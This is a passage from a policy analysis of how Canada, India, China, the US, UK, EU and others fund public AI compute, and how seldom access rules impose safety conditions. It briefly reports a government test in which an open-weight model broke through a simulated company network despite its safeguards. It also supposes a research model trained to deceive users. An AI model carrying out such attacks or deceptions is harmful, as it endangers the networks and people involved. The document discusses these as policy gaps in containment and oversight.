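Most governments outside Britain, the United States and the European Union argued for public compute on the grounds that local researchers and start-ups could not get enough chips, that rivals had more, and that the country relied too much on foreign suppliers. Many of these governments were also paying for AI safety work, and some announced both on the same day. But they treated compute and safety as separate purchases, and seldom connected them in their national plans.

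### Canada: C$2 billion for compute, C$50 million for safety

Canada has published the fullest record of any of these countries, including the scoring scheme for its supercomputer. The record starts in April 2024, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced C$2.4 billion for AI. The release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) lists C$2 billion for compute, C$50 million for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$5.1 million to enforce a proposed AI law. Most of the rest was for start-ups, business adoption and retraining.

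Trudeau argued that compute would attract investment and talent and help Canadian companies compete, and he presented the whole package as a source of good jobs for younger people. The Institute was to help Canada understand and guard against "advanced or nefarious" AI systems, but he did not say whether it would use the new computing power. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the compute funding was a response to calls from executives.

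Compute therefore got forty times as much as the Institute, though that ratio overstates the difference in priority because chips cost far more than a small team of researchers. Later events are better evidence of the difference. The proposed AI law died in January 2025, when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session, so the C$5.1 million for enforcing it no longer had a purpose. The compute programme continued under the next prime minister and grew.

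Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, set out the problem in *Consultations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compute*. Generative AI had sharply raised demand for compute, other countries were investing, and Canada had fallen from 15th to 23rd out of 61 countries in a ranking of AI infrastructure. Officials contrasted this with Canada's 10 per cent share of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second largest of any country. Yet ISED's *What We Heard Report*, published in November 2024, put the share at 3 per cent and ranked Canada sixth. The two figures may come from different sources, but Trudeau had used the higher one to promote the package.

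None of the 13 questions in ISED's consultation was about the risks of AI, so respondents had little chance to raise safety. The questions covered access to compute, Canadian ownership, talent, partnerships and long-term priorities. The consultation received 942 online responses, about half of them from industry. Companies complained mostly about price, and 45 per cent of the Canadian AI firms named the cost of cloud services as a barrier. Researchers were more worried about supply, since they could already use public machines for free but had to wait for them.

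ISED found that data sovereignty was not a main concern for most participants when they looked for compute, though it mattered a great deal in healthcare, defence and finance. The government had already put "sovereign" in the name of its strategy in April, before the consultation. The consultation gives much stronger support for cheaper and more plentiful compute than for Canadian compute.

Participants noted that other countries see Canada as a leader in "ethical AI" and suggested using this reputation to attract talent and foreign investment. Some European lawmakers had hoped to use trustworthiness in the same way.

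### How Canada's idea of sovereignty changed

In December 2024 the Canadian government divided the C$2 billion into three parts (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024). Up to C$700 million would help companies build commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion would pay for public machines, and up to C$300 million would subsidise computing time for small and medium-sized firms through an AI Compute Access Fund.

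ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* gives global competitiveness as its first reason, followed by domestic capacity, economic growth, and the protection of Canadian data and intellectual property. It also funds a smaller secure facility for government and industry research, including on national security. ISED did not mention the Safety Institute, which had opened a month earlier and would have been an obvious user of a secure facility.

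When the Government of Canada (2025) opened the Access Fund in June 2025, it began by promising to "mitigate [AI's] risks and foster trust" in the technology, but the promise had little effect on the fund's rules. Under ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), officials judge projects on factors such as market potential, technical readiness, finances and benefits to Canada. A strong applicant should understand AI regulation, but the listed factors don't include the risks of the model itself.

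The subsidy rates show that the government wanted to favour Canadian cloud services. It would pay two-thirds of their cost but only half the cost of foreign ones, and it would stop paying for foreign services from April 2027. At first, however, "Canadian" was defined broadly. A multinational qualified if it had a company registered in Canada and kept the machines and data there, so customers of a large American cloud company with a data centre in Montreal could get the higher rate.

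The government tightened this within a year and a half. Potter (2026) reported in *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* that it added C$700 million to the Fund in November 2026, bringing the total to C$1 billion, and began to favour Canadian-owned clouds. Sovereignty had first meant keeping the machine on Canadian soil, and now it also meant keeping the profits and control in Canadian hands. The first call for projects under the new terms is for health and life sciences.

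### Scoring a supercomputer

Canada's largest public project is a national AI supercomputer. The government invited bids in April 2026 and offered the builder up to about C$890 million over seven years. In its announcement, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026), it said researchers needed computing power to "innovate, compete and lead".

ISED's *Program guide* for bidders shows how much each reason counted in scoring bids. Technical execution counts for 60 per cent of the score. The other 40 per cent covers five priorities: more capacity, quick delivery, room to expand, sovereignty and governance, and economic impact.

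ISED considers sovereignty at every stage of choosing a bid. It rejects a bid before scoring unless the bidder shows that Canadians will control the facility throughout its life. Canadian control then earns points in both parts of the assessment. ISED accepts that some hardware will be foreign, but wants safeguards so that no foreign party can unilaterally cut off the machine.

The programme may fund 12 kinds of activity, one of which is work to advance the "safe, ethical, and responsible use" of AI. This is the only mention of safety, and there is no mention of the Safety Institute. Proposing such work does not raise a bidder's score, because none of the 35 categories that ISED scores is about the safety of AI systems. The categories do extend beyond speed to cybersecurity, fire protection, cooling, Indigenous participation and the number of jobs created.

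The guide is for the organisation that builds the machine. A separate provider will support users and allocate computing time, and could still receive instructions about safety research. ISED also requires that Canadian institutions decide who uses the machine "and for what purposes". It wrote this rule to keep foreign vendors and governments out, but it would also let Canada reject a dangerous project or prioritise a safety project.

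### Trust as a route to adoption

Mark Carney's government launched a wider AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) says the strategy makes security and safety "paramount". In a release, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) also promised to expand the Safety Institute so that it could carry out transparent evaluations of AI models.

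ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* argues that safety supports growth and that trust is "not a brake on innovation". Canada had fallen behind in using AI, with only 12 per cent of businesses using it to produce goods or services. The government wants 60 per cent to do so by 2034. Canada also ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians saw it as a threat to humanity. According to the strategy, people will not adopt technology they think is dangerous, so the government has to make AI safe if it wants them to use it.

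This gives safety a more prominent place than it had in any of Canada's compute documents. The argument is sensible, but it justifies safety work by its effect on public confidence, which safety research can reduce. If the Institute found that a popular model deceived its users, Canadians would have good reason to trust AI less. A certification label might do more for adoption than that finding, even if it did less for safety. The strategy funds both kinds of work, so the concern is which would be cut if money got tight.

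The strategy deals with compute and safety in separate sections. The C$50 million to expand the Institute is in the first of six pillars, on protecting Canadians, under a heading about making AI infrastructure safe and trustworthy. Although the heading refers to infrastructure, the actions under it cover model evaluations, labels for AI-generated content, certification and technical standards, but not the supercomputer. That is in the fourth pillar, on sovereignty. The government comes closest to linking the two in that pillar, where it writes that Canada needs people who can evaluate the safety of advanced models, but it doesn't go on to offer them time on the supercomputer.

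The November 2026 budget followed the same arrangement. According to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026), the government proposed to back 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity "alongside" funding for digital regulation and AI governance. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, presented the plan as help for small start-ups that larger buyers were crowding out. An H100 chip uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, so 500 megawatts could run about 350,000 of them, more than half the number the EU hopes to get from seven gigafactories.

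Canada has shown that it can ask for something in return for welcoming large computing facilities. In September 2026, 23 organisations including Anthropic, Google and Meta promised that their data centres would not raise power prices or waste water, the effects that neighbours notice first (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). A similar pledge to give the Safety Institute some computing time would have cost the companies very little.

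### India: paying for other people's GPUs

India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts its budget at about 10,000 crore (100 billion) rupees, or $1.14 billion, and describes a combination of state-backed computing and AI tools that private firms develop for India's many languages. The Cabinet's summary listed wider access to compute first, then data, home-grown AI and talent, and ethical AI last.

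"Safe and Trusted AI", one of the Mission's seven parts, received about 20 crore rupees (about $2 million), while compute received about 4,560 crore. Safety's share of the whole Mission was around 0.2 per cent, far below Canada's 2 per cent. The safety money was for responsible-AI projects, home-grown tools, self-assessment checklists and guidelines. Much of that is cheap, but $2 million would not pay for much research on advanced models.

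India had previously relied on state-owned machines such as AIRAWAT, an AI supercomputer at a government computing centre in Pune. Under the Mission it approved private suppliers and paid part of their customers' bills. This was quicker than building a machine, and it left the suppliers with the risk that their chips would become outdated. In January 2025 the government announced more than 18,000 GPUs under the scheme and, at the same event, a national AI safety institute that would work through a network of universities and other partners.

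The subsidy fits some of India's reasons better than others. It makes compute cheaper for start-ups almost immediately. But Davies and Vipra argue that subsidies cannot create sovereignty on their own, because the country still depends on the same chip suppliers, and that they may simply enrich established companies. Singh and Sengupta think India is building sovereign "inputs", such as compute, without the means to control what comes out. They point to weak arrangements for managing updates, correcting bias and monitoring how models behave after release. A safety programme would include much of this, so better safety would also give India more control over its AI.

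Another Indian idea, Open Cloud Compute, would connect many smaller providers in a shared network. Davies and Vipra think such networks can help a domestic computing industry grow.

### China: moving the computing to the power

China's first reasons were electricity and land. In February 2022 its planning agency approved eight national computing hubs under a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most demand for computing was in the rich eastern cities, while the west had more space and more renewable energy. Sending suitable computing work west would relieve the eastern power grid and bring investment to poorer provinces.

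The United States did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China until that October, so self-reliance cannot have been the plan's only original reason. It became far more important once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best American chips, giving the government a new justification for a programme it had already started.

Chinese city governments had their own motives. Wuhan opened an AI computing centre in 2021 that ran on Huawei's chips, which gave local firms computing power and Huawei a customer. Chengdu and other cities later issued compute vouchers. Cities that do this are competing with each other for start-ups, as well as helping China compete with America.

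Chinese officials have paid attention to AI risk. Rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require security assessments for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. They also call for more sharing of compute and encourage developers to use "secure and trustworthy" chips, software and computing resources. The phrase describes the equipment, as it does in the EU's gigafactory tender. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translated promise of AI safety may refer to censorship or hacking as much as to losing control of a system.

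A single sentence in China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which came into force in January 2026, directs the state to build computing infrastructure, improve ethical standards and strengthen its monitoring of AI risks. The sentence does not make the computing and safety provisions depend on each other. A company can receive a computing voucher under one policy and undergo a safety assessment under another.

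This conclusion is less certain than the one about Canada. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviewed research on AI sovereignty in several countries and found that English-language evidence covers Chinese finance and implementation unevenly. Cities also have many voucher rules and change them often. If a city gave vouchers only to developers whose models had passed a national assessment, it would have made safety, or at least the state's version of it, a condition of public compute.

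### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf

Japan treated compute as an economic security problem. It wanted to have computing capacity if foreign suppliers failed, so it subsidised domestic cloud companies under a 2022 law designed to protect supplies of critical goods. In April 2024 it promised five of them up to ¥72.5 billion. The government had set up an AI safety institute two months earlier, within an agency that promotes information technology.

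South Korea's government says it wants the country to join the United States and China as a leading AI power. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country, about 50,000 of them for the public sector. Korea's AI Basic Act took effect the following January. It requires the government to support AI data centres, gives the national safety institute a legal basis, and puts safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Like California, Korea covered compute and frontier safety in one law without making safety a condition of public support.

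Singapore, a smaller market, made a less nationalistic argument. Its 2023 strategy, "AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world", listed compute and a trusted environment as two of the things AI development needs. The government later budgeted more than S$1 billion over five years for compute, talent and industry. The strategy presents trust as part of what makes Singapore a good place to do business, much as Canada later presented it as a way to increase adoption.

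The Gulf states have fewer money worries. Singh and Sengupta describe how Saudi Arabia founded a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models, and how the United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft and the local firm Core42 towards what it calls the first fully AI-native government. They conclude that both countries value sovereignty highly. But both also need American chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed HUMAIN and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. These US requirements were the Gulf's most demanding rule about compute, and they were meant to stop the chips from reaching unauthorised users.

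### Paid for together, with nothing to connect them

| Government and date | Compute | Safety in the same package | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, April 2024 | C$2 billion | C$50 million for a safety institute | None |
| India, March 2024 | About 4,560 crore rupees | About 20 crore rupees | None; separate parts of one mission |
| China, January 2026 | A duty to build infrastructure | A duty to monitor risks | Same sentence, no condition |
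| South Korea, January 2026 | Support for data centres | A safety institute, and duties for large models | Same law, no condition |
| Canada, June 2026 | A public supercomputer | C$50 million to expand the institute | None; separate pillars |

Britain guarantees its security institute a share of the national machines, and the EU has a vague legal test for projects that use its AI factories. No country in the table has done either at national level.

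Governments may have kept computing programmes separate from safety institutes for practical reasons. They divide work between departments, and the staff who buy cooling equipment may not have the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous. A safety institute can also rent computing time with its own budget. That would be a good reason for the separation if the institutes had enough money, but the Canadian institute's C$50 million has to cover salaries, research and evaluations as well as chips. A reserved share of a C$890 million machine could help it more than a modest budget increase.

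Canada agreed in October 2026 to join the European supercomputing programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). If membership gives Canadians access to the AI factories, European rules will require their projects to be "trustworthy and ethical" to run in Germany or Finland. The published plans for Canada's own machine include no such requirement.

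### How typical is the sovereignty argument?

Tran observes that national strategies increasingly cite public compute, domestic models and local cloud services as proof of sovereignty. Tran objects that a list of assets doesn't show who can change course when something goes wrong. A country might own a machine but be unable to replace its supplier, or have a regulator with strong powers but too few experts to use them.

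Tran also asks whether evidence of a problem can reach someone with the authority to act on it, which is a good test for a safety institute. If Canada's institute discovered that a model being trained on the national supercomputer was dangerous, it could publish its findings, but ISED's guide doesn't require the operator to consider them. Tran's review is more useful for its questions than for its statistics, because Tran chose the 72 works selectively and compared only the United States, China and France.

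Researchers who study sovereignty can leave safety out as easily as governments do. Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, propose a formula for how sovereign a country's AI is:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

Here *D* is control over data, *C* is compute, *M* is control over models, and *N* is how well AI reflects local languages, values and priorities. Each *w* is the weight a government gives to the corresponding item. In their model, compute and data reinforce each other, so new chips give a country more control over models if it also has good data to train on. They therefore advise India to invest in both together. The model also subtracts a penalty for dependence on foreigners, and this penalty rises as a country becomes more open.

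The score does not fall when what a country builds is dangerous. A government could spend heavily on compute, train a model that helps people make weapons, and get a higher score. One could try to fit safety into the "values" term, but that term mainly covers language, culture and national priorities. This seems about right as a description of how governments think about sovereign AI.

Events in 2026 made the sovereignty argument much stronger. In June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. The same month, Canada's new strategy warned against platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw.

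Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use this episode to argue for national AI on security grounds. They argue that advanced models are becoming useful for defending computer networks and that a foreign government can cut off access to them within days, so a country that relies on them is exposed. But they don't think most countries can solve this by training their own. The cost of a leading model has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such systems.

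They recommend the cheaper option of running models on national machines, including open-weight models that no foreign company can switch off. This is a better argument for a mid-sized public machine than the hope of catching up with OpenAI. Hosting models also creates a safety problem that the compute strategies do not discuss. A company that runs a model can watch for misuse and block it, but a government that downloads and hosts the model has to do this itself.

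There is already evidence of this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards turned off, succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can learn to contain such systems on its own equipment without owning a frontier model, so a country with a mid-sized machine and a small safety institute already has most of what it needs to start.

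## Who may use the machines, and what must they promise?

People who apply for public computing time mostly have to show that they work in the right country, that their project suits the programme, and that they will share what they find. The rules on conduct are thinner and deal mainly with privacy, export control and the security of the machine. In their published calls and terms, the British, American and European programmes do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, write a safety plan, or get approval before releasing a model's weights. (Weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

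### Country, sector and size

Where applicants work usually matters more than their nationality. Users of the NAIRR Pilot must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, but only a few of its resources require US citizenship. Some machines are at federal sites with their own restrictions, so the NAIRR Pilot's first call asked for the citizenship of every team member who needed an account.

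Britain has a similar rule. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call for scientific projects that opened in November 2025, required applicants to be in the UK for the length of the project and to come from a university, a research organisation, a public body, a charity or a UK-registered business.

The EU's eligibility rules are broader, at least for its older machines. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list 44 countries and territories whose organisations may apply for the EU's share of time on supercomputers acquired before 2020. The list includes Israel, Tunisia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, so a British team that AIRR turns down can still apply to use some European machines.

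Access terms for companies differ between programmes. The US pilot admits start-ups and small businesses that have federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US government supercomputing centre. In Europe, *Access calls for AI Factories*, from EuroHPC's LUMI supercomputer in Finland, explains that small AI companies can use the AI factories free of charge for innovation, while other industrial users can pay. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* describes a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized organisations and a Gateway route for researchers from any UK organisation.

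The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is enough to run eight GPUs for about seven weeks, which is close to the needs of the doctoral student usually cited in complaints about the compute divide. The November 2025 call offered between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours, the top of which equals about eight days of all of Isambard-AI. Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity* describes another call that offered up to 1,400,000 GPU-hours.

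Applicants who want more computing time generally face closer review. The NAIRR Task Force wanted staff to approve small requests, worth about $1,000, in under two weeks, while panels of experts would meet quarterly to judge larger ones. EuroHPC also sends its largest industrial requests to experts. The extra questions are about the project's quality, its feasibility and whether it needs so many chips.

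### What the American Task Force wanted

The Task Force proposed the most elaborate safeguards of any programme discussed here, nearly all of them about privacy and civil rights. The central safeguard was an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people. Its members would include specialists in privacy, civil liberties and ethics, and would represent users, scientific societies, advocacy groups and government.

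The board would examine whether users treated AI and data ethically, check the fairness of the datasets on offer, and handle complaints. It would also advise on "AI risks and blind spots", which is broad enough to cover a dangerous model. But it could only advise, and the organisation running NAIRR would choose its members and receive its reports. If the board met only twice a year, the minimum required, it could not have looked closely at individual proposals, because the review panels would meet twice as often.

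The board would have had more influence through the criteria it helped to write. The operator was to work with the board on criteria for judging every proposal "from a privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties perspective", then send them to a federal steering committee and publish them. Users would complete training on these subjects before getting access and repeat it every year.

For security, the Task Force chose the Five Safes, which work as follows:

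- Safe projects: someone reviews and approves the research.
- Safe people: users sign security agreements and complete training, and the operator monitors their access.
- Safe settings: a central platform enforces the security rules.
- Safe data: the operator guards against privacy breaches and stops people from working out whose records they are looking at.
- Safe outputs: the operator controls and checks what leaves the system.

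The last of these is the closest the plan came to a check on releasing model weights. A researcher who trained a model on hospital records, for instance, might have to let someone inspect the model before taking it away, in case it revealed a patient's details. The inspection could also catch a model that was dangerous for other reasons, but the Task Force designed it to prevent unauthorised disclosure, so inspectors would have been looking for that.

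The Task Force also wanted a public register of projects. Each entry would list the team, the data, the research questions and methods, the expected value to the public, and the expected results with their due dates. The register would be a modest safety measure, because outsiders could spot a worrying project in time to object. Anyone would also have an easy, confidential way to report concerns about research integrity.

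### What the pilot adopted

The pilot adopted the Task Force's structure more readily than its safeguards. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) described four parts: NAIRR Open for most research, NAIRR Secure for work that needs privacy or security protections, and two others for software and teaching. The Task Force had proposed the same split between open and secure zones.

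The NAIRR Pilot also adopted a shorter version of the public register, which lists the lead researcher's name and institution, the project's title and a summary. Outsiders can see that a project exists, but they have to rely on the summary to learn about its data and methods. Researchers must send the pilot brief progress updates after one month and three months, and then a three-page final report.

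The ethics board, the civil rights criteria and the yearly training do not appear in the instructions for the first call. Reviewers judged proposals on fit with the theme, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the machines, the team's experience and the computing required. Applicants did have to mention restrictions on their material, such as export-controlled code or personal health information, so that the pilot could find a suitable machine.

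The pilot's theme was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It invited projects on testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and harder to attack, and ensuring that they follow "societal values" and meet "safety guarantees". Other subjects, such as healthcare, were secondary. No other call discussed here made safety so clearly the purpose of the computing time.

Yet applicants to the pilot were asked only whether their project would contribute to safety, not whether the project itself was safe. Suppose a team wanted to train a model to deceive its users in order to study how to detect deception. The proposal would have fitted the theme very well, and the instructions would not have required the team to explain how it would keep the model contained. This omission hardly matters for most projects, but containment is the main practical question for the few that build harmful behaviour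 on purpose.

The theme soon broadened. ALCF's page lists 13 focus areas for the call that opened in May 2024. One is research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", and the others include cancer treatment, manufacturing, farming and the creation of open-source models. Researchers no longer had to show any connection with safety to be among the pilot's priorities.

The Task Force had wanted controls and policies in place from the outset, but discussion of the missing rules continued after the pilot had begun. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, brought dozens of academics together to consider policies and good practice for NAIRR (NYU Tandon, *Stakeholders in the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) convene*). She presented the results at the pilot's first annual meeting in February 2025, 13 months after the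 launch (Stoyanovich 2025, *Trustworthy AI Workshop Report*).

NSF had still not settled the rules when it invited bids for a permanent operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The centre would set "appropriate security requirements" for users, partners and resources, and would have to support a forum where users elect their own leaders. NSF left open whether it would create an advisory board for the whole programme.

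In the same document, NSF changed NAIRR's fourth goal from advancing trustworthy AI to advancing "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The new wording is arguably closer to technical safety research than the Task Force's. But NSF suggested measuring the programme's success by patents, start-ups, jobs and conference papers, and included no measure of interpretability or trust. An operator that follows those suggestions will have little reason to ask users harder questions about safety.

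### Who decides what is "trustworthy and ethical" in Europe?

Unlike the American programme, EuroHPC is legally required to limit access to its AI machines to proposals for trustworthy and ethical AI. Its calls for proposals contain little detail on how it applies this test.

The procedure was in place before the duty came into force in July 2024. In a call for AI projects that spring, EuroHPC JU (2024) had two independent experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 overall. EuroHPC then gave out computing time first come, first served until none was left.

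A year later, with the new law and its ethical condition in force, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) announced a "focus on ethical Artificial Intelligence". The experts' criteria were essentially the same as before: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. EuroHPC sets further obligations in separate terms of reference, which could include an ethics check outside the scoring.

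Experts who object to a project on ethical grounds can still give it a low score for impact. Under the 2024 scoring rules, an impact score below 3 was enough to reject a proposal, whatever its other scores. But the proposal would then have failed on impact rather than ethics. This is a clumsy way to apply a legal test, and it would leave no clear record of what EuroHPC considers unethical.

Companies usually go through a faster process, with three tracks:

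- Playground, for beginners with small requests, gives access within two working days.
- Fast Lane, for experienced users, offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days.
- Large Scale, for anything bigger, has regular deadlines.

The ADR Association (2025), a European body for AI, data and robotics, describes expert panel review only for the Large Scale track. The other two tracks are first come, first served. Stoehr's *AIF User Journey* describes an eligibility check by EuroHPC for these two, with access in two to ten days. Some start-ups that have won European Innovation Council awards skip further evaluation and go to the front of the queue. They have already been through one competition, though the Council may have judged them on different criteria.

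A two-day check is reasonable if the worry is a dangerous frontier model, because the Fast Lane maximum would run about 23 GPUs for three months, too few to train one. It is much less suitable if "ethical" also covers surveillance or discrimination, because a company needs very little computing power to build a system that unfairly rejects job applicants. The law uses one phrase for both kinds of problem.

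It is hard to tell whether EuroHPC has ever refused a proposal for being untrustworthy. Its Governing Board publishes decisions approving selected projects. In November 2026, for example, EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page listed the approval of projects from the eighth round of a call for its largest allocations. Such decisions don't explain why other proposals were rejected. Even a complete list of refusals might not help if reviewers had recorded ethical objections as low scores for impact.

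The 2024 call set one clear limit on use. Applicants promised EuroHPC JU that they would not use their results for military purposes. This promise is easier to understand and enforce than a promise to be ethical, though EuroHPC would still have to find out what a company did with its model after the project ended.

The EU sets more conditions when it offers more computing time. In its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a European model with at least 400 billion parameters, the winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, participating companies must be under EU control and have experience of developing large models. They must also commit to European values, open science and compliance with the AI Act. The rules on control and experience are fairly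 precise, but "European values" is no clearer here than in the law.

### The contract for Isambard-AI

Britain's AIRR has no law like Europe's, but its users sign a detailed contract. According to STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most university research, decides who gets time on Isambard-AI and has discretion over priorities. UKRI also tells applicants to accept the terms and conditions in the AIRR portal. The University of Bristol, which hosts the machine, sets out users' duties in its *Access Terms*.

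Users may run only the project they described when they applied. They must also give accurate answers in any due diligence assessment, obey British and American export controls, and send data only to and from approved places. Bristol bans use for illegal or immoral purposes, such as fraud, terrorism, violence and pornography. The ban would suit almost any university computer, and it covers intentional harm but not a team that trains a dangerous model by accident.

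Bristol requires users to follow government guidance on AI, any British AI laws and, "where relevant", the EU's AI Act. The EU requirement protects Bristol if a user later offers a model in Europe. The contract doesn't add a safety standard of Bristol's own, so it is only as strict on AI as the laws it refers to.

The standard terms also limit safety research by barring use of the machine for work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British government security classification. Researchers can study how a model deceives people or gets around its safeguards, but they would have to go elsewhere to do tests involving secret information about weapons, which are among the tests a government body is best placed to do.

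The grant agreement for Isambard-AI gives safety a more prominent place. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces parts of that agreement, lists "AI safety research" first among the machine's intended purposes. The text dates from when AISI was still the Frontier AI Taskforce, so it reflects the priorities that ministers announced at Bletchley, which have since largely disappeared from press releases.

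An ethics clause in the agreement also requires UKRI and the university to identify ethical issues in "the Project" and get any necessary approval before that work begins. But the agreement defines the Project as buying and running the machine and managing access to it, and expressly excludes users' research. A user's own university may have an ethics committee, but the clause doesn't require each user's project to go through one.

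AIRR's selection process partly fills this gap. In the November 2025 call, the UK government listed four criteria: fit with the priority areas, ambition, evidence that the research needed more computing power, and "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". The panel consisted of AI researchers, other scientists and computing experts. The government did not mention specialists in ethics or security, or explain how much the ethics criterion counted. No British law requires reviewers to consider ethics. EuroHPC has such a law but does not include ethics in the criteria it lists.

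The same call shows that the contract's list of purposes has little effect on who gets time. The priority areas were materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI systems that make scientific discoveries. A safety researcher could perhaps have applied under the last of these to study how an automated laboratory goes wrong, but a study of whether chatbots lie would have been hard to fit under any of them.

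Once a project is running, Bristol can halt any program to protect the machine or other users, and suspend people who seem to be breaking the terms. It can also end access if someone's use "poses a security risk to the System or any third party", which would presumably cover a model that started attacking other computers. Users must pay Bristol's costs if their work leads to a claim by someone else, so their universities have a financial reason to be careful.

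Bristol can use these powers only if it finds out that something is wrong. It can ask users for information to check that they are following the terms, but the main terms don't require users to report a model that turns out to be dangerous. A conscientious researcher would probably report it anyway, but a contract is mostly useful for dealing with researchers who wouldn't.

### Start-ups on a machine that bans commercial use

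Bristol's standard terms forbid "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI. Users may not do research for private gain, and they must make their results freely available for the benefit of society. These rules suit a university laboratory but are a poor fit for the companies that ministers now want AIRR to support.

The Sovereign AI Fund offers its companies free computing time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. That is more than AIRR's first two machines could supply in a year. The Fund said founders were building frontier models, cybersecurity tools and drug discovery platforms, and needed infrastructure to "develop products at the frontier".

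A company would probably struggle to develop a product under a contract that bans commercial use and requires it to give away the results. The companies may have separate terms or use the Cambridge machine, Zenith, or the government may distinguish between doing research and selling what comes out of it. The Fund's announcement doesn't explain which applies, and mentions no conditions on the computing time. Britain's subsidy law limits the help that any AIRR user can receive, but its purpose is to protect competition, not to prevent start-ups from training dangerous models.

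The Fund may have safety conditions even if an announcement doesn't mention them, because an investor can impose rules privately when it chooses a company. But public rules would be more useful here than for most AIRR projects, because the same cybersecurity or drug discovery model can both help and harm, and a company has more reason than a university to release its model quickly.

Davies and Vipra recommend that governments explore conditions on access, but mainly to stop private companies from capturing the value of public spending. They also want users to make environmental commitments. Bristol's ban on commercial use protects the public's investment, but crudely, because it excludes the companies that could turn research into products.

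### Canada and India

The subsidy schemes in Canada and India mainly protect public money. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund chooses firms largely for their commercial promise and their value to the country. It also favours applicants who understand AI regulation. This criterion is somewhat like Bristol's rule on obeying AI law, but it assesses a company's knowledge without placing any obligation on its conduct.

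India's ban on reselling subsidised computing time is sensible because GPU-hours are worth more on the open market than users pay for them, but the ban does not restrict what users train.

Bristol can stop a program directly, but under both these schemes a cloud company runs the machine. The government can withdraw the money if it learns of a problem, but the cloud company is much better placed to notice one and cut off access.

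### The rules side by side

The table compares the main conditions of the programmes that give out time on particular machines. It also includes the Task Force's plan so that readers can see what the pilot left out.

| Programme | Who may apply | Purpose | Conduct | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Task Force plan, 2023 | US-based researchers and students; small firms with certain federal awards | AI research, with priority for academics | Ethics board, civil rights criteria, yearly training, Five Safes | Open source with exceptions; detailed public register |
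| NAIRR pilot | US-based organisations; small firms with federal grants | Safety in the first call; one of 13 areas later | Progress reports; citizenship rules for a few resources | Open and publishable; short public listing |
| AIRR (UK) | UK-based researchers and UK-registered businesses | Priority sciences in the largest calls | Ethics as a criterion in the 2025 call; due diligence and export control on Isambard-AI | Freely available under Isambard-AI's standard terms |
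| EuroHPC AI factories | Organisations in the EU and associated countries; free for small AI firms | "Trustworthy and ethical" AI, by law | Expert review for scientific and large industrial requests | Final report; help with publicity |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (EU) | Companies under EU control, with optional research partners | One model of at least 400 billion parameters | European values, AI Act compliance | Open science |

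### No test before training, and no check before release

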